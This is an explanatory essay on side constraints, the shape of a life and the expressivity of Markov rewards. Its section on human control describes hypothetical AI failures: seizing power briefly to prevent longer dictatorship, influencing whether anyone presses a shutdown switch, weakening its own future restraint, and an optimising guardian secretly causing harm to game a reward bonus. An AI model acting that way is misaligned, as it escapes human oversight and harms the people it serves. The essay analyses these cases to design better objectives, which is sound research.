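A utility over histories can easily rank the gift above the robbery, for example by subtracting a penalty c for every rights violation in the history h, whoever commits it. This penalty creates a problem when one violation would prevent several others.

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, calls this approach a utilitarianism of rights. He imagines someone who could calm a mob by knowingly punishing an innocent person. Suppose the mob will otherwise attack five people, and that all six wrongs are equally serious. Punishing the innocent person lowers U(h) by c and refusing lowers it by 5c, so an agent that maximises U(h) will punish the innocent person.

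Raising the penalty makes this worse. The margin is 40 points if c is 10, and 4,000 if c is 1,000. If the penalty is infinite, both options score minus infinity and can't be ranked. Giving rights strict priority over all other goods doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that minimises violations before it considers anything else will still punish the innocent person.

Nozick's alternative is the *side constraint*, a limit on what an agent may do whatever the act would achieve. The agent first rules out the forbidden actions and then pursues its goals using the rest, much as Sen's guest first ruled out certain chairs. The right not to be killed forbids killing one person even when nothing else would stop a murderer from killing three. Nozick's reason is that people are separate. The person killed has only one life and gains nothing from the others' rescue.

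Many philosophers find it paradoxical to forbid a violation that would prevent more violations, because if violations are bad, fewer of them should be better. According to the encyclopedia entry, the paradox depends on two assumptions: that killing is wrong because its results are bad, and that the badness of separate killings adds up. Nozick rejects both. His view is hardest to accept when the numbers are very large, and he leaves open whether constraints hold when breaking one would avert a catastrophe.

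### Whose violation, and when

Defenders of maximising reply that the mistake in the calculation above was to count everyone's violations alike. To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which choosing the best outcome always gives the same verdicts as the theory. The philosopher James Dreier does this by counting whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant among the action's consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one himself. A bystander has reason to prefer one broken promise to two. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can rank his own breach as worse than the other two together. Douglas Portmore is a prominent defender of this approach.

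An absolute ban can be treated the same way. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats a ban on lying as roughly the rule that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Value in these theories has to be relative to a time as well as to an agent, and a calculation with finite disvalues shows why.

| Cost of each violation | Agent commits one now | Others commit five | Agent commits five later |
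|---|---|---|---|
| 10, whoever commits it | −10 | −50 | −50 |
| 1,000 if the agent's own, otherwise 10 | −1,000 | −50 | −5,000 |
| 1,000 if the agent's own and committed now, otherwise 10 | −1,000 | −50 | −50 |

In the top row, the agent will commit one violation to prevent five by anyone. In the middle row, it won't commit one to prevent five by other people, but it will commit one now to avoid committing five later. It refrains in both cases only in the bottom row. Even there, it will commit one violation to prevent more than a hundred by others, unless the designer makes the penalty for its own present violation infinite.

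This repair replaces the single function U(h) with a different ranking for each agent and each moment, and these rankings can conflict. On Monday, an agent with the bottom row's ranking assigns a penalty of only 10 to its own violation on Tuesday. If that violation would bring benefits worth 50, the agent on Monday wants it to happen, but on Tuesday, when the penalty is 1,000, it will refuse. A capable agent could use Monday to weaken its own future restraint. It could also get another agent to commit a violation, since violations by others carry a small penalty too. The designer can prevent both by counting it as a violation to arrange one, but then has to decide what counts as arranging.

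In an earlier paper, *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, Nozick granted that someone may always be able to produce a "gimmicky" function whose maximisation mirrors their moral views in some area. This raises the same worry about emptiness as the example of the customer who keeps swapping pizzas. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that consequentialism isn't empty. He takes it to mean that an action is right if and only if it brings about the best available world, and lets its defenders choose any theory of what makes a world good. Some moral theories still don't fit, because they violate one of three conditions that Brown calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

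*Agent neutrality* means that everyone uses the same ranking of worlds. Suppose Abe could stop Bert from breaking a promise only by breaking one himself, and Bert is in the same position towards Abe. A constraint against breaking promises requires Abe to choose the world where only Bert breaks one, and Bert to choose the world where only Abe does. No single ranking can put each of these worlds above the other. The condition of *no moral dilemmas* holds because, at least with finitely many options, some option is always at least as good as the rest. This excludes theories on which a person who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whichever one they keep. *Dominance* means that if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y can't be right in any other choice that includes x, because x must be the better world.

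Dreier and Portmore can answer the point about Abe and Bert by giving up agent neutrality, as in the table. Someone writing an objective needs only the right verdicts, so it matters little to them whether the result still counts as consequentialism. But an agent-relative score is harder to check in practice than a count of violations, because the auditor needs to know who was responsible for each violation as well as that it happened. Responsibility is often disputed when several people or programs contributed.

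### Keeping people in control

The same problem arises for control over AI. The goal that humans will remain in control, from *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, rules out taking power from people now and returning it later. A utility function over histories can express this goal by subtracting 1 for every year in which people lack control. But if the penalty is the same whoever takes control away, an AI that could prevent five years of dictatorship by seizing power for one year would score −1 for seizing it and −5 for holding back, so it would seize power.

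Steven Byrnes proposes that an AI should score each possible plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips (a stand-in for whatever result someone wants) and, separately, on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The AI combines the scores, perhaps in a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. Byrnes gives no formula for control and expects an AI to learn the concept as people learn "going to the football game", which covers what happens on the way as well as at the end.

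The AI's choice depends heavily on how it combines the scores. Suppose a cautious plan gets 60 for results and 100 for control, and a plan that takes some decisions away from people gets 95 and 80. With equal weights the averages are 80 and 87.5, so the AI chooses the second plan. A minimum control score of 95 would exclude that plan, and would work much like one of Nozick's constraints. A minimum of 100 might exclude every ambitious plan, because each carries some risk of weakening human control, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept.

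Byrnes discusses several objections. A learned concept of control could break down in unfamiliar situations. The AI might notice this and mark the plan down or ask a person, but Byrnes considers the question hard and open. He is more confident that an AI would reject a plan to rewrite itself to escape control, since the plan would get a very low control score. Because the score covers the whole plan, it avoids the disagreement between Monday and Tuesday. It does not protect against the AI changing itself by accident.

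Readers of the proposal were more critical. One wanted the control score written out mathematically for a toy environment, and expected a powerful optimiser to find bad plans that scored well on both counts. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, and that he was trying to rebut the claim that this line of research was doomed, not to present a finished plan. Another reader argued that control depends on what would happen if people tried to use it. If an AI scores well whenever the switch and the shutdown go together, it has a reason to influence whether anyone presses the switch. This seems a serious gap, because a history in which nobody touches the switch doesn't show whether it works.

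In a later comment, Byrnes called himself "somewhat more skeptical" of this direction than he had been two years before. In June 2025 he published *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*. In December 2025, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributed much of people's concern for things other than results to an innate drive connected with other people's approval, a drive that powerful future AIs may lack. That explanation weakens an argument in his original proposal, which cited humans as evidence that an agent can care about both results and other things and still be highly capable.

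### How someone came to hold power

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Most of it relies on Claude's judgement, but it also contains a few *hard constraints*, which have the same structure as Nozick's. They restrict Claude's own actions rather than giving it goals to promote. Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, but the constraint doesn't require it to do whatever would prevent one. Anthropic accepts the uncomfortable consequence that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's much more dangerous bioweapons attack. Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint by refusing to act, so the constraints can never conflict.

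Nozick defends constraints by appealing to the standing of the person whose rights are at stake, whereas Anthropic defends them because it wants Claude to be predictable and reliable. Anthropic's reasons for caring about process are therefore at least partly instrumental, so better ways of checking an AI's judgement could weaken the case for some of the constraints.

One of Claude's hard constraints forbids helping any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less flagrant cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how someone is gaining or using power. Building better products and winning elections are fair methods, while fraud, coercion and evading constitutional limits are not. So two companies could have the same market share but differ in legitimacy if one made a better product and the other hid its product's dangers from regulators. This applies Nozick's idea that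 justice depends on how a distribution came about to power, without adopting his views on tax.

Besides asking how power was acquired, Anthropic asks whether it remains subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether those involved are acting openly. These extra tests are useful because a purely historical test of power gives odd results. The encyclopedia entry on Nozick describes a gang that seizes a state apparatus built on murder and plunder, then has a sincere change of heart and uses it only to protect people's rights. It seems wrong to judge that state mainly by its founding. A purely historical test also has the opposite problem, because it would favor a leader who wins a fair election and then closes the courts.

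The same questions apply to Anthropic's own power over Claude. According to a critique in Lawfare, Anthropic's framing of the constitution overstates its legitimacy and obscures who holds the power to shape AI behaviour. Anthropic does tell Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Claude usually has to apply these tests to a history it can't check. People who want help with a power grab can lie about having followed a fair process, or win a real vote by deceiving the voters. Anthropic treats secrecy as often a warning sign, and adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing the history. If Claude finds itself persuaded that helping one party gain outsized power would be good, it should take this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it.

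## Two lives with equally good years: when order and cause matter

Nozick's principles are about how people came to hold what they have. History can also affect how well a single life goes for the person living it. Suppose we could measure someone's welfare in each of four years, and it runs 2, 4, 6, 8 in one life and 8, 6, 4, 2 in another. Both add up to 20, yet many people would rather have the first.

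Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, uses a similar pair of lives to attack the *additive view*, on which a life is exactly as good for someone as the sum of their welfare at each moment. Velleman claims only that it is reasonable to think the rising life is better, which is enough for the argument because the additive view rules this out in advance. The additive view also implies that a happy childhood adds a fixed amount to the value of a life, whatever disasters follow. But nobody who has read the first chapters of a biography thinks that fifteen happy years have already secured part of the value of its subject's life.

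Dale Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example by the philosopher Larry Temkin in which one life has levels of well-being of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 over five twenty-year periods, and a second life has the same levels in reverse. If the second life ended at 12 instead of 10, an additive theorist would judge it the better life because its total would be slightly higher.

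### Sum, sequence and cause

A simple repair is to add a bonus for improvement. If w₁ to w₄ are the four yearly figures and b is the size of the bonus, the score becomes:

V = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + b(w₄ − w₁)

With b = ½, the rising life scores 20 + 3 = 23 and the falling life scores 20 − 3 = 17.

Velleman thinks a formula like this still misses what people care about. He suspects that a politician who had forgotten everything about their own life wouldn't much mind whether they had ten years of success in their thirties or their fifties. A preference for the later success appears only when it comes at the end of a long climb and the earlier success comes just before a fall. The details of the climb matter too, since years of toil might end in an election victory or in a winning lottery ticket that made the toil pointless.

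Suppose two people each lose a business in the first year, and both lives have yearly scores of 2, 4, 6, 8. One person recovers because of an unexpected inheritance. The other works out why the business failed and uses the lesson to build a better one. Any rule that takes only the four numbers as input, however complicated, must score these lives equally. A rule that separates them must also use a fact about how the first year led to the others. The last column below adds 5 points when someone puts a misfortune to good use.

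| Life | Yearly welfare | Sum | Sum and improvement | Sum, improvement and use of misfortune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Recovery by inheritance | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Recovery by learning | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 23 | 28 |

Velleman compares this with the view that the justice of a distribution depends on whether people deserve their shares, which we can't tell from the amounts alone.

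The extra fact is also harder to record than a sequence of welfare levels. A complete diary could show the failure, the later success and everything in between without settling whether the success would have come anyway. (A theorem about summed rewards, which the next section explains, sets a different limit on what an objective can express step by step.)

Velleman's main evidence is the way people think about learning from misfortune. If only the total counted, someone urged to learn from a personal tragedy could reasonably answer that they would rather learn just as much from a book. Most people would feel that this answer missed the point. Velleman argues that a useful lesson changes what the misfortune means in the story of a life, so that it is no longer a complete loss, even though it was just as bad at the time.

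### Does the slope itself matter?

The second pair of lives is a stronger objection to the additive view than the first. *It’s Not the Slope that Matters* sets out the hedonist Fred Feldman's reply to the first pair. If people notice that their lives are improving and enjoy it, that pleasure belongs in the yearly figures, so the sums were never equal. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the trend could do them any good. Feldman also suspects that people mistake their own pleasure in thinking about a rising life for a benefit to the person who lives it.

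*It's Not the Slope that Matters* offers a kinder explanation, based on hope and memory. At any moment, people sensibly want the best future still open to them, and would rather have bad things behind them than ahead. Someone halfway through the falling life would gladly switch to the second half of the rising one. The resulting life, 8, 6, 6, 8, is attractive because it adds up to 28, even though it isn't a rising life. Similarly, if a genie offered to replace five past years of suffering with five happy ones, it would be strange to refuse in order to keep an upward slope.

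Experiments confirm that people prefer improvement, but they also give reasons to distrust that preference. In 1991, William Ross and Itamar Simonson asked people to compare losing $15 and then winning $85 with the same two events in reverse. About 73% said that ending on the win would make them happier. An additive theorist can accept this result, since people who feel happier have more welfare. Other results cast more doubt on the intuition. Ed Diener and colleagues found in 2001 that people rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly above the same life with some merely pleasant years added, though presumably few of them would turn down the extra years themselves. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, participants held one hand in painfully cold water for a short spell and a longer one. Most chose to repeat the longer spell, because the water became slightly less cold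 at the end. People judging a whole episode seem to give its ending too much weight and its length too little.

Dorsey, who thinks that the shape of a life does matter, agrees that the slope has no value of its own. If it did, a weekend that began with a hangover and ended with a good party would be better than one with the party first, which Dorsey finds implausible. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow accepts that conclusion, holding that gaining welfare is good in itself and losing it is bad in itself. Glasgow's example is a year that begins in loneliness and unemployment and ends, by luck, in love and a good job. Most people prefer it to the same year in reverse.

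Antti Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, replies that readers of this example assume the person wanted love and work all along, so the better year is also a story of success. Elizabeth Harman offers a harder case for Kauppinen. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse, but neither did anything to bring the change about. The first life still seems preferable. Kauppinen suggests that people who identify with a group share in its successes, but calls this answer speculative. Glasgow's view explains the case more easily, so the slope may have some value, though probably not much.

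Dorsey holds that a rising life is usually a sign of something else, such as a long project that succeeded, but the sign is not always reliable. The American footballer John Riggins had his greatest success at 33 and the baseball manager Jack McKeon in his seventies, and Dorsey sees no reason in that to prefer McKeon's life. An improvement bonus therefore rewards the sign itself, and it rewards a lucky heir as much as someone whose life improved through learning.

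### Which connections count

People who agree that the connections between events matter disagree about which connections do. Connie Rosati defends the *narrativity thesis*, which the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) describes as the view that a life's welfare value depends at least partly on its narrative unity. Rosati's *The story of a life* (2013) argues that telling stories about our lives helps us see ourselves as agents with some authority over them. Kauppinen puts the value in the events themselves, whether or not anyone tells a story about them. This difference affects how easily someone could fake the good. If an anonymous friend secretly bought everything the new business sold, the owner would have an inspiring but false story of recovery. The story itself might still do the owner good, but on Kauppinen's view it would lack most of the value of a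 real recovery.

Dunkle (2021) argues in *Growth and the Shape of a Life* that growth is valuable but redemption isn't. On this view, suffering has no special value, because a person could grow through good years as well as bad ones. Donald Bruckner holds in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction* that a life's shape has value only for people who want it, and can be bad for people who don't.

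### Putting the connections into the yearly figures

An additive theorist can also keep adding up the years but change their values. Suppose the lesson makes the year of failure worth 4 instead of 2, because it turned out to be useful, and makes the final year worth 11 instead of 8, because the success was earned. That life now totals 4 + 4 + 6 + 11 = 25, while the heir's still totals 20. Dorsey defends this kind of adjustment and credits a version of it to John Broome, whose rule for describing outcomes came up in the case of the comfortable chair. Dorsey points out that winning a famous sports trophy by accident isn't as good for someone, even at the time, as winning it after years of training. Dorsey also argues that the adjusted sum can rank lives exactly as Velleman would.

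James Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, raises a dilemma for this proposal. If the original figures left out the connections between years, correcting them makes the totals unequal, so the puzzle about two lives with equal sums never existed. If the figures already included the connections, the additive view has to call the lives equally good, which denies the intuition it was trying to explain. Brown also objects that the proposal would let later events change how well off someone had been earlier. For example, an athlete's moment of triumph would have been worth less because the athlete behaved insufferably at a party a year later.

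This dispute matters less to someone who only needs an objective that ranks lives correctly, since both methods can produce the same ranking. But the adjusted sum is no easier to compute, because nobody can fill in the first year's figure until they know whether the failure turned out to be useful in later years.

### When causing hardship pays

An objective that rewards overcoming hardship gives an agent a reason to cause hardship. Velleman notices a related absurdity. If a step toward a goal added value by being useful, on top of the value of the goal itself, people would have to pursue their goals by the most roundabout route they could find.

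A guardian manages a young person's affairs and maximises total welfare plus 5 points for any hardship overcome. Left alone, the young person would have four years worth 6 each, for a total of 24. If the guardian secretly ruined the first year, it would be worth only 2, but the young person would learn something that raised the last year to 8. The four years would then total 22 (2 + 6 + 6 + 8), and the 5 points for hardship would bring the guardian's score to 27. The guardian therefore ruins the first year, even though this leaves the young person worse off by 2.

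In general, if the hardship reduces welfare by h, the lesson adds g and the bonus is r, causing the hardship raises the score whenever r is greater than h − g, which here means any bonus above 2. The guardian may even accept a risk of failure. Suppose the young person has a 20% chance of never recovering, with years of 2, 4, 4, 4 and a total of 14. The expected score from causing the hardship is 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 14 = 24.4, still above 24, although expected welfare has fallen to 20.4.

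Glasgow considered whether valuing improvement could justify causing pain for the sake of a better slope, and proposed a cap. The value of a slope should always be less than the difference between its first and last moments. In the formula for V, this means keeping b below 1. Rearranging the formula shows why that helps:

V = (1 − b)w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + (1 + b)w₄

If b is greater than 1, the first year has a negative weight, so making it worse raises the score. If b is below 1, every year has a positive weight, and harm that brings no benefit never raises the score. But the cap doesn't stop the guardian, because this harm also brings a smaller benefit later. With b = ½, ruining the year gives 22 + 3 = 25, against 24 for leaving the young person alone. *It’s Not the Slope that Matters* also objects to the cap because, if total welfare must always outweigh the slope, total welfare seems to explain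 which life is better and leaves little for the slope to explain.

Kauppinen's formula gives no bonus for hardship itself, and Kauppinen says that people are better off without hardship, other things being equal. The formula multiplies an event's contribution to a goal by the worth of the goal and by how far the person deserves to succeed. Suppose someone makes 2 units of progress towards a goal worth 3, with a desert of 1, for a score of 6. An obstacle sets them back by 1 unit, and they make up the loss by using more skill and willpower, which raises their desert to 2. Their net progress is still 2, but their score is now 12. A guardian who maximised this score would put obstacles in the way of anyone likely to overcome them. This example is a good reason to use the formula only as Kauppinen offers it, as a rough guide for comparing lives, and not as a target for an optimiser.

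### Crediting only some hardships

The natural fix is to give the bonus only for hardship that the guardian didn't cause. This removes the reason to ruin the first year. But suppose the same loss is about to happen anyway and a warning from the guardian would prevent it. The guardian didn't cause the loss, so staying silent earns the bonus. A stricter rule gives the bonus only for hardship that would have happened whatever the guardian did.

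| What the guardian does | Total welfare | Score if any hardship counts | Score if hardship the guardian caused doesn't count | Score if only unavoidable hardship counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the young person out of trouble | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Stays silent about a coming loss | 22 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Causes the loss | 22 | 27 | 22 | 22 |

Only the last column puts keeping the young person out of trouble first. The stricter rule also covers a guardian who gets someone else to cause the loss, because the guardian could have avoided it by not asking. But the rule has to take into account everything the guardian could have done from the start. Otherwise the guardian could throw away the means of preventing a loss and then call the loss unavoidable. When a loss really is unavoidable, the guardian can still earn the bonus for its intended purpose, helping the young person make something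 good of the loss.

The rule is hard to check because an auditor has to know which losses the guardian could have prevented, and much of the evidence may come from the guardian's own records.

The rule also withholds the bonus from a coach who sets a hard training programme. That matters little if later gains outweigh the hardship. For example, a tough first year followed by better ones (4, 6, 8, 8) adds up to 26, which beats 24 without any bonus. It matters more for someone like the climber on Everest, who wants the difficulty itself. A guide who had to prevent every hardship would send the climber up by helicopter, so the rule needs an exception for hardship that people knowingly choose. But that exception gives the guardian a reason to persuade the young person to choose hardship.

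## Always walking in the same direction: a task that step-by-step rewards cannot express

On the additive view, the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. With Markov rewards, the value of behaviour is likewise a sum over steps, and some tasks can't be expressed this way whatever rewards the designer picks. One such task is always walking in the same direction. A robot on a grid can move left, right, up or down, and has to keep to one direction, but it can be any of the four.

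Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward expresses this task if the state is only the robot's position. You can't tell from the current square and move whether a step to the left continues a straight walk or turns a corner. That alone doesn't prove the result, because a sum of rewards can sometimes express more than any single reward does.

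### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. She might state the task in one of three ways.

She could give a *set of acceptable policies*, which for the walk would be always left, always right, always up and always down. She could instead give an *ordering of policies*, which might rank some as excellent, some as tolerable and some as terrible, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she could give an *ordering of trajectories*, which ranks histories of a fixed length. This could express a preference for reaching a goal safely within thirty steps.

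A reward function expresses the task if the values it produces match what Alice asked for. The value of a policy is its expected total reward from the starting state. The agent usually multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If Alice gave a set of acceptable policies, each of them must have a strictly higher value than every policy outside the set. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal values. For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues found an example that no Markov reward can express.

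### Washing up on one evening out of two

The proof uses a world with two states and two actions, in which the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a household robot should wash up on either Monday or Tuesday, but not both. The states are the two evenings, action 1 is washing up, and action 2 is leaving the dishes. The policy (1,2) means washing up on Monday only, and V(1,2) is its value. The acceptable policies are (1,2) and (2,1), and the unacceptable ones are (1,1) and (2,2).

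Monday and Tuesday come round whatever the robot does. Let m and n be the discounted numbers of visits to the two states, which are therefore the same for every policy. Then:

V(i,j) = m·R(Monday, i) + n·R(Tuesday, j)

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding the values of the two unacceptable ones:

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

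If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards works. The table shows one attempt, with a single visit to each evening and no discounting.

| Policy | Monday's reward | Tuesday's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash up on Monday only | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Wash up on Tuesday only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
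| Wash up on both evenings | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Wash up on neither | 2 | 4 | 6 |

These rewards make one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst. A designer who was happy with Monday and didn't need Tuesday as an alternative would have no difficulty. The same sum also rules out the corresponding ordering of trajectories, because each policy here produces exactly one trajectory.

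Abel and colleagues show that step-by-step rewards still cannot express the task when actions affect which state comes next. A more general argument covers both that case and the grid. If changing the move of one of the four straight-line policies on a single square would raise its value from some squares without lowering it from any, the changed policy is at least as good from the start but isn't one of the four, so the reward doesn't express the task. If no such change would improve any of the four, then by a standard theorem about improving policies, all four are optimal from every square. Each of the four moves is then optimal on every square, so a zigzag is optimal too, and the reward again fails to express the task.

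A Markov reward can still make the four straight walks better than any other walk if the robot always starts on the same square in the middle of the grid and its moves never go wrong. The designer gives 1 for any move from the starting square, 1 for each further move outwards along that square's row or column, and 0 for everything else. This works because the robot's position on one of these lines determines which way it should go. But the reward can't separate "always left" from a policy that goes left along the starting row but would turn on squares the robot never reaches. A designer who cares only about the actual walk can ignore that difference as long as the robot never slips or starts somewhere else.

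### A test for whether a reward exists

For a known world with finitely many states and actions, a computer can check whether a suitable Markov reward exists. Abel and colleagues use the fact that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Once the computer has calculated these weights, every comparison between two policies is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The computer can then use *linear programming*, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, to search for rewards that satisfy them all.

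In the strict version, the program requires all acceptable policies to have the same value, and that value to exceed the value of each unacceptable neighbour by at least a margin ε. A neighbour is a policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the program returns the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task. Checking the neighbours is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour before it reaches an acceptable one, so the starting policy can't be better than that neighbour. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but two acceptable ones have at most 16 neighbours in total.

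For the washing-up, V(1,1) and V(2,2) would each have to be at least ε below the shared value of the acceptable policies. Adding these two conditions and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the test correctly shows that no reward exists.

Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random tasks. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, using worlds with four states and three actions except when varying those numbers. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. More were expressible when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't limited to specially constructed examples, but the experiment doesn't measure how often a designer will meet one, since people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random.

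### When rewards are enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The washing-up robot looks like a counterexample. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies exactly which preferences the hypothesis covers, which depends on what the rewards can be based on.

It starts with the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on preferences between gambles. Completeness requires that for any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third possibility never changes which one is better. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble that yields either A or C is as good as B. If preferences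 over histories meet these conditions, each history h can be assigned a utility U(h) such that one gamble is better than another exactly when its average utility is higher.

A designer can turn any such utility into rewards by paying, at each step, the change in U that the step makes:

reward for step t after history h = U(h followed by t) − U(h)

These rewards add up to the final utility, apart from a constant. Suppose U is 1 if the robot washes up on exactly one evening and 0 otherwise. Washing up on Monday earns 1. Washing up on Tuesday earns −1 if the robot washed up on Monday, and 1 if it didn't. The task is easy to express, but the reward for Tuesday has to depend on what the robot did on Monday.

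For a reward that looks only at the current step, preferences must meet a fifth condition, called *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it requires:

U(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·U(h)

Here γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may vary with the step. The first step can add a fixed amount to the total and shrink the differences between possible continuations, but it can't reverse their ranking. In the washing-up task, the first step does reverse the ranking, since washing up on Tuesday is good after an idle Monday and bad after a busy one.

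The five conditions are necessary and sufficient, so step-by-step rewards can express any goal that meets them. Surprisingly, reaching a summit without help is such a goal if the discount can vary between steps. The designer sets γ(t) to 0 for any step that involves help and to 1 for the other steps of the climb, so nothing that happens after a helicopter ride counts. The running product of the discounts then acts as a one-bit memory of whether the climber has had help. Most reinforcement learning uses the same discount at every step, which rules out this approach.

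*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* compares policies only by the histories they produce, so it assumes that policies are equally good if they differ only in situations the agent never reaches. Someone who cares about what the agent would have done in those situations has to reject that assumption, and letting rewards depend on the past won't help them.

### Minimum standards, risk and ways back

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a harder test by requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the designer also needs sensible comparisons between imperfect ones. Without this requirement, the problem is often trivial. For example, if only one fixed policy has to be optimal, a reward of 1 for each action it prescribes is enough, as in Rohin Shah's proof.

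They first consider tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward. A single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. It therefore can't express strict priority for one objective, judging a policy by its worst score, or a minimum standard, except in trivial cases such as a standard that every policy meets. In the earlier example of AI plans scored for results and for human control, a designer who averages the two scores may be able to use one reward, but a designer who insists on an average control score of at least 95 generally can't.

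Memory doesn't solve this problem when the standard applies to an average or a probability. Suppose a mountain guide wants the best chance of reaching the summit, provided the chance of needing rescue is no more than 10%. Plan A has a 20% chance of success and no chance of rescue. Plan B has a 60% chance of success but a 20% chance of rescue, so the guide prefers A. Now suppose the guide first tosses a coin and stays at home if it lands tails. Plan B then has a 30% chance of success and an acceptable 10% chance of rescue, while plan A has only a 10% chance of success. The guide now prefers B, which violates independence, so no utility over histories can represent the guide's preferences, let alone a Markov reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes the same point about constrained problems in general.

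Attitudes to risk are easier to accommodate. Many people would rather have 5 units for certain than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The certain 5 then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, the only changes to a reward that preserve its ranking of all conceivable histories are rescaling its total and adding a constant. Therefore, no new Markov reward can have a total equal to the square root of the old total. If the running total is kept in memory, though, the designer can set the reward at each step to √(new total) − √(old total).

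Their last group of tasks, which they call *modal*, depends on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, an agent may be told always to be able to return to its starting point, which it can do without ever going back. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but the designer has to work out which states allow a return. No single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. This matters most for an agent that has to explore, since the designer can't list the dead ends in a place nobody has mapped.

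### Adding a small memory

Storing the relevant part of the past in the state, as described earlier, fixes the simpler failures. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) let the designer attach rewards to statements about the past in a *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "once", "always so far" and "since". For the summit, the statement would be "at the top now, and always so far without help". Their algorithm converts the problem into an ordinary one with a larger set of states and a Markov reward, so the designer doesn't have to build those states by hand.

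In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) store the past in extra variables, each updated from its previous value and the current state. The 1996 method can produce the smallest possible set of states, but it has to list them all, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the world. The 1997 method avoids this listing and lets the planning algorithm ignore history that turns out not to matter. For example, if the weather is too bad to attempt a delivery, the agent no longer needs to remember when the customer placed the order.

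In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues put the memory into the reward machines described earlier, which a designer can draw. A separate *labelling function* detects relevant events in the world and passes them to the machine. In their main example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and taking it to an office, but nothing if it breaks a decoration on the way.

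For the earlier summit machine, the labelling function must output two events, "help" and "top". The machine gives a reward of 1 only for reaching the top without ever leaving the state "unaided so far". Suppose the helicopter lands just below the summit, so both people walk the last few metres.

| Step | Event on the climb | State and reward | Event on the flight | State and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
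| 1 | None | Unaided so far, 0 | Help | Aided, 0 |
| 2 | None | Unaided so far, 0 | Help | Aided, 0 |
| 3 | Top | Finished, 1 | Top | Aided, 0 |

The third step is the same for both people, but only the climber gets a reward. The reward isn't Markov if the state is just a position on the mountain. It becomes Markov once the state also records whether the person has had help, as in "just below the summit, unaided so far", and ordinary learning algorithms then apply.

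The designer could also keep the original states and subtract a penalty f for boarding the helicopter. The earlier chances of success were 30% for the climb and 95% for the flight, so the flight would score 0.95 − f on average, and the climb would be better only if f were above 0.65. The designer therefore has to know the chances in advance, and a penalty that is high enough on one mountain may be too low on another. The machine avoids this problem because it gives the flight 0 whatever the chances are.

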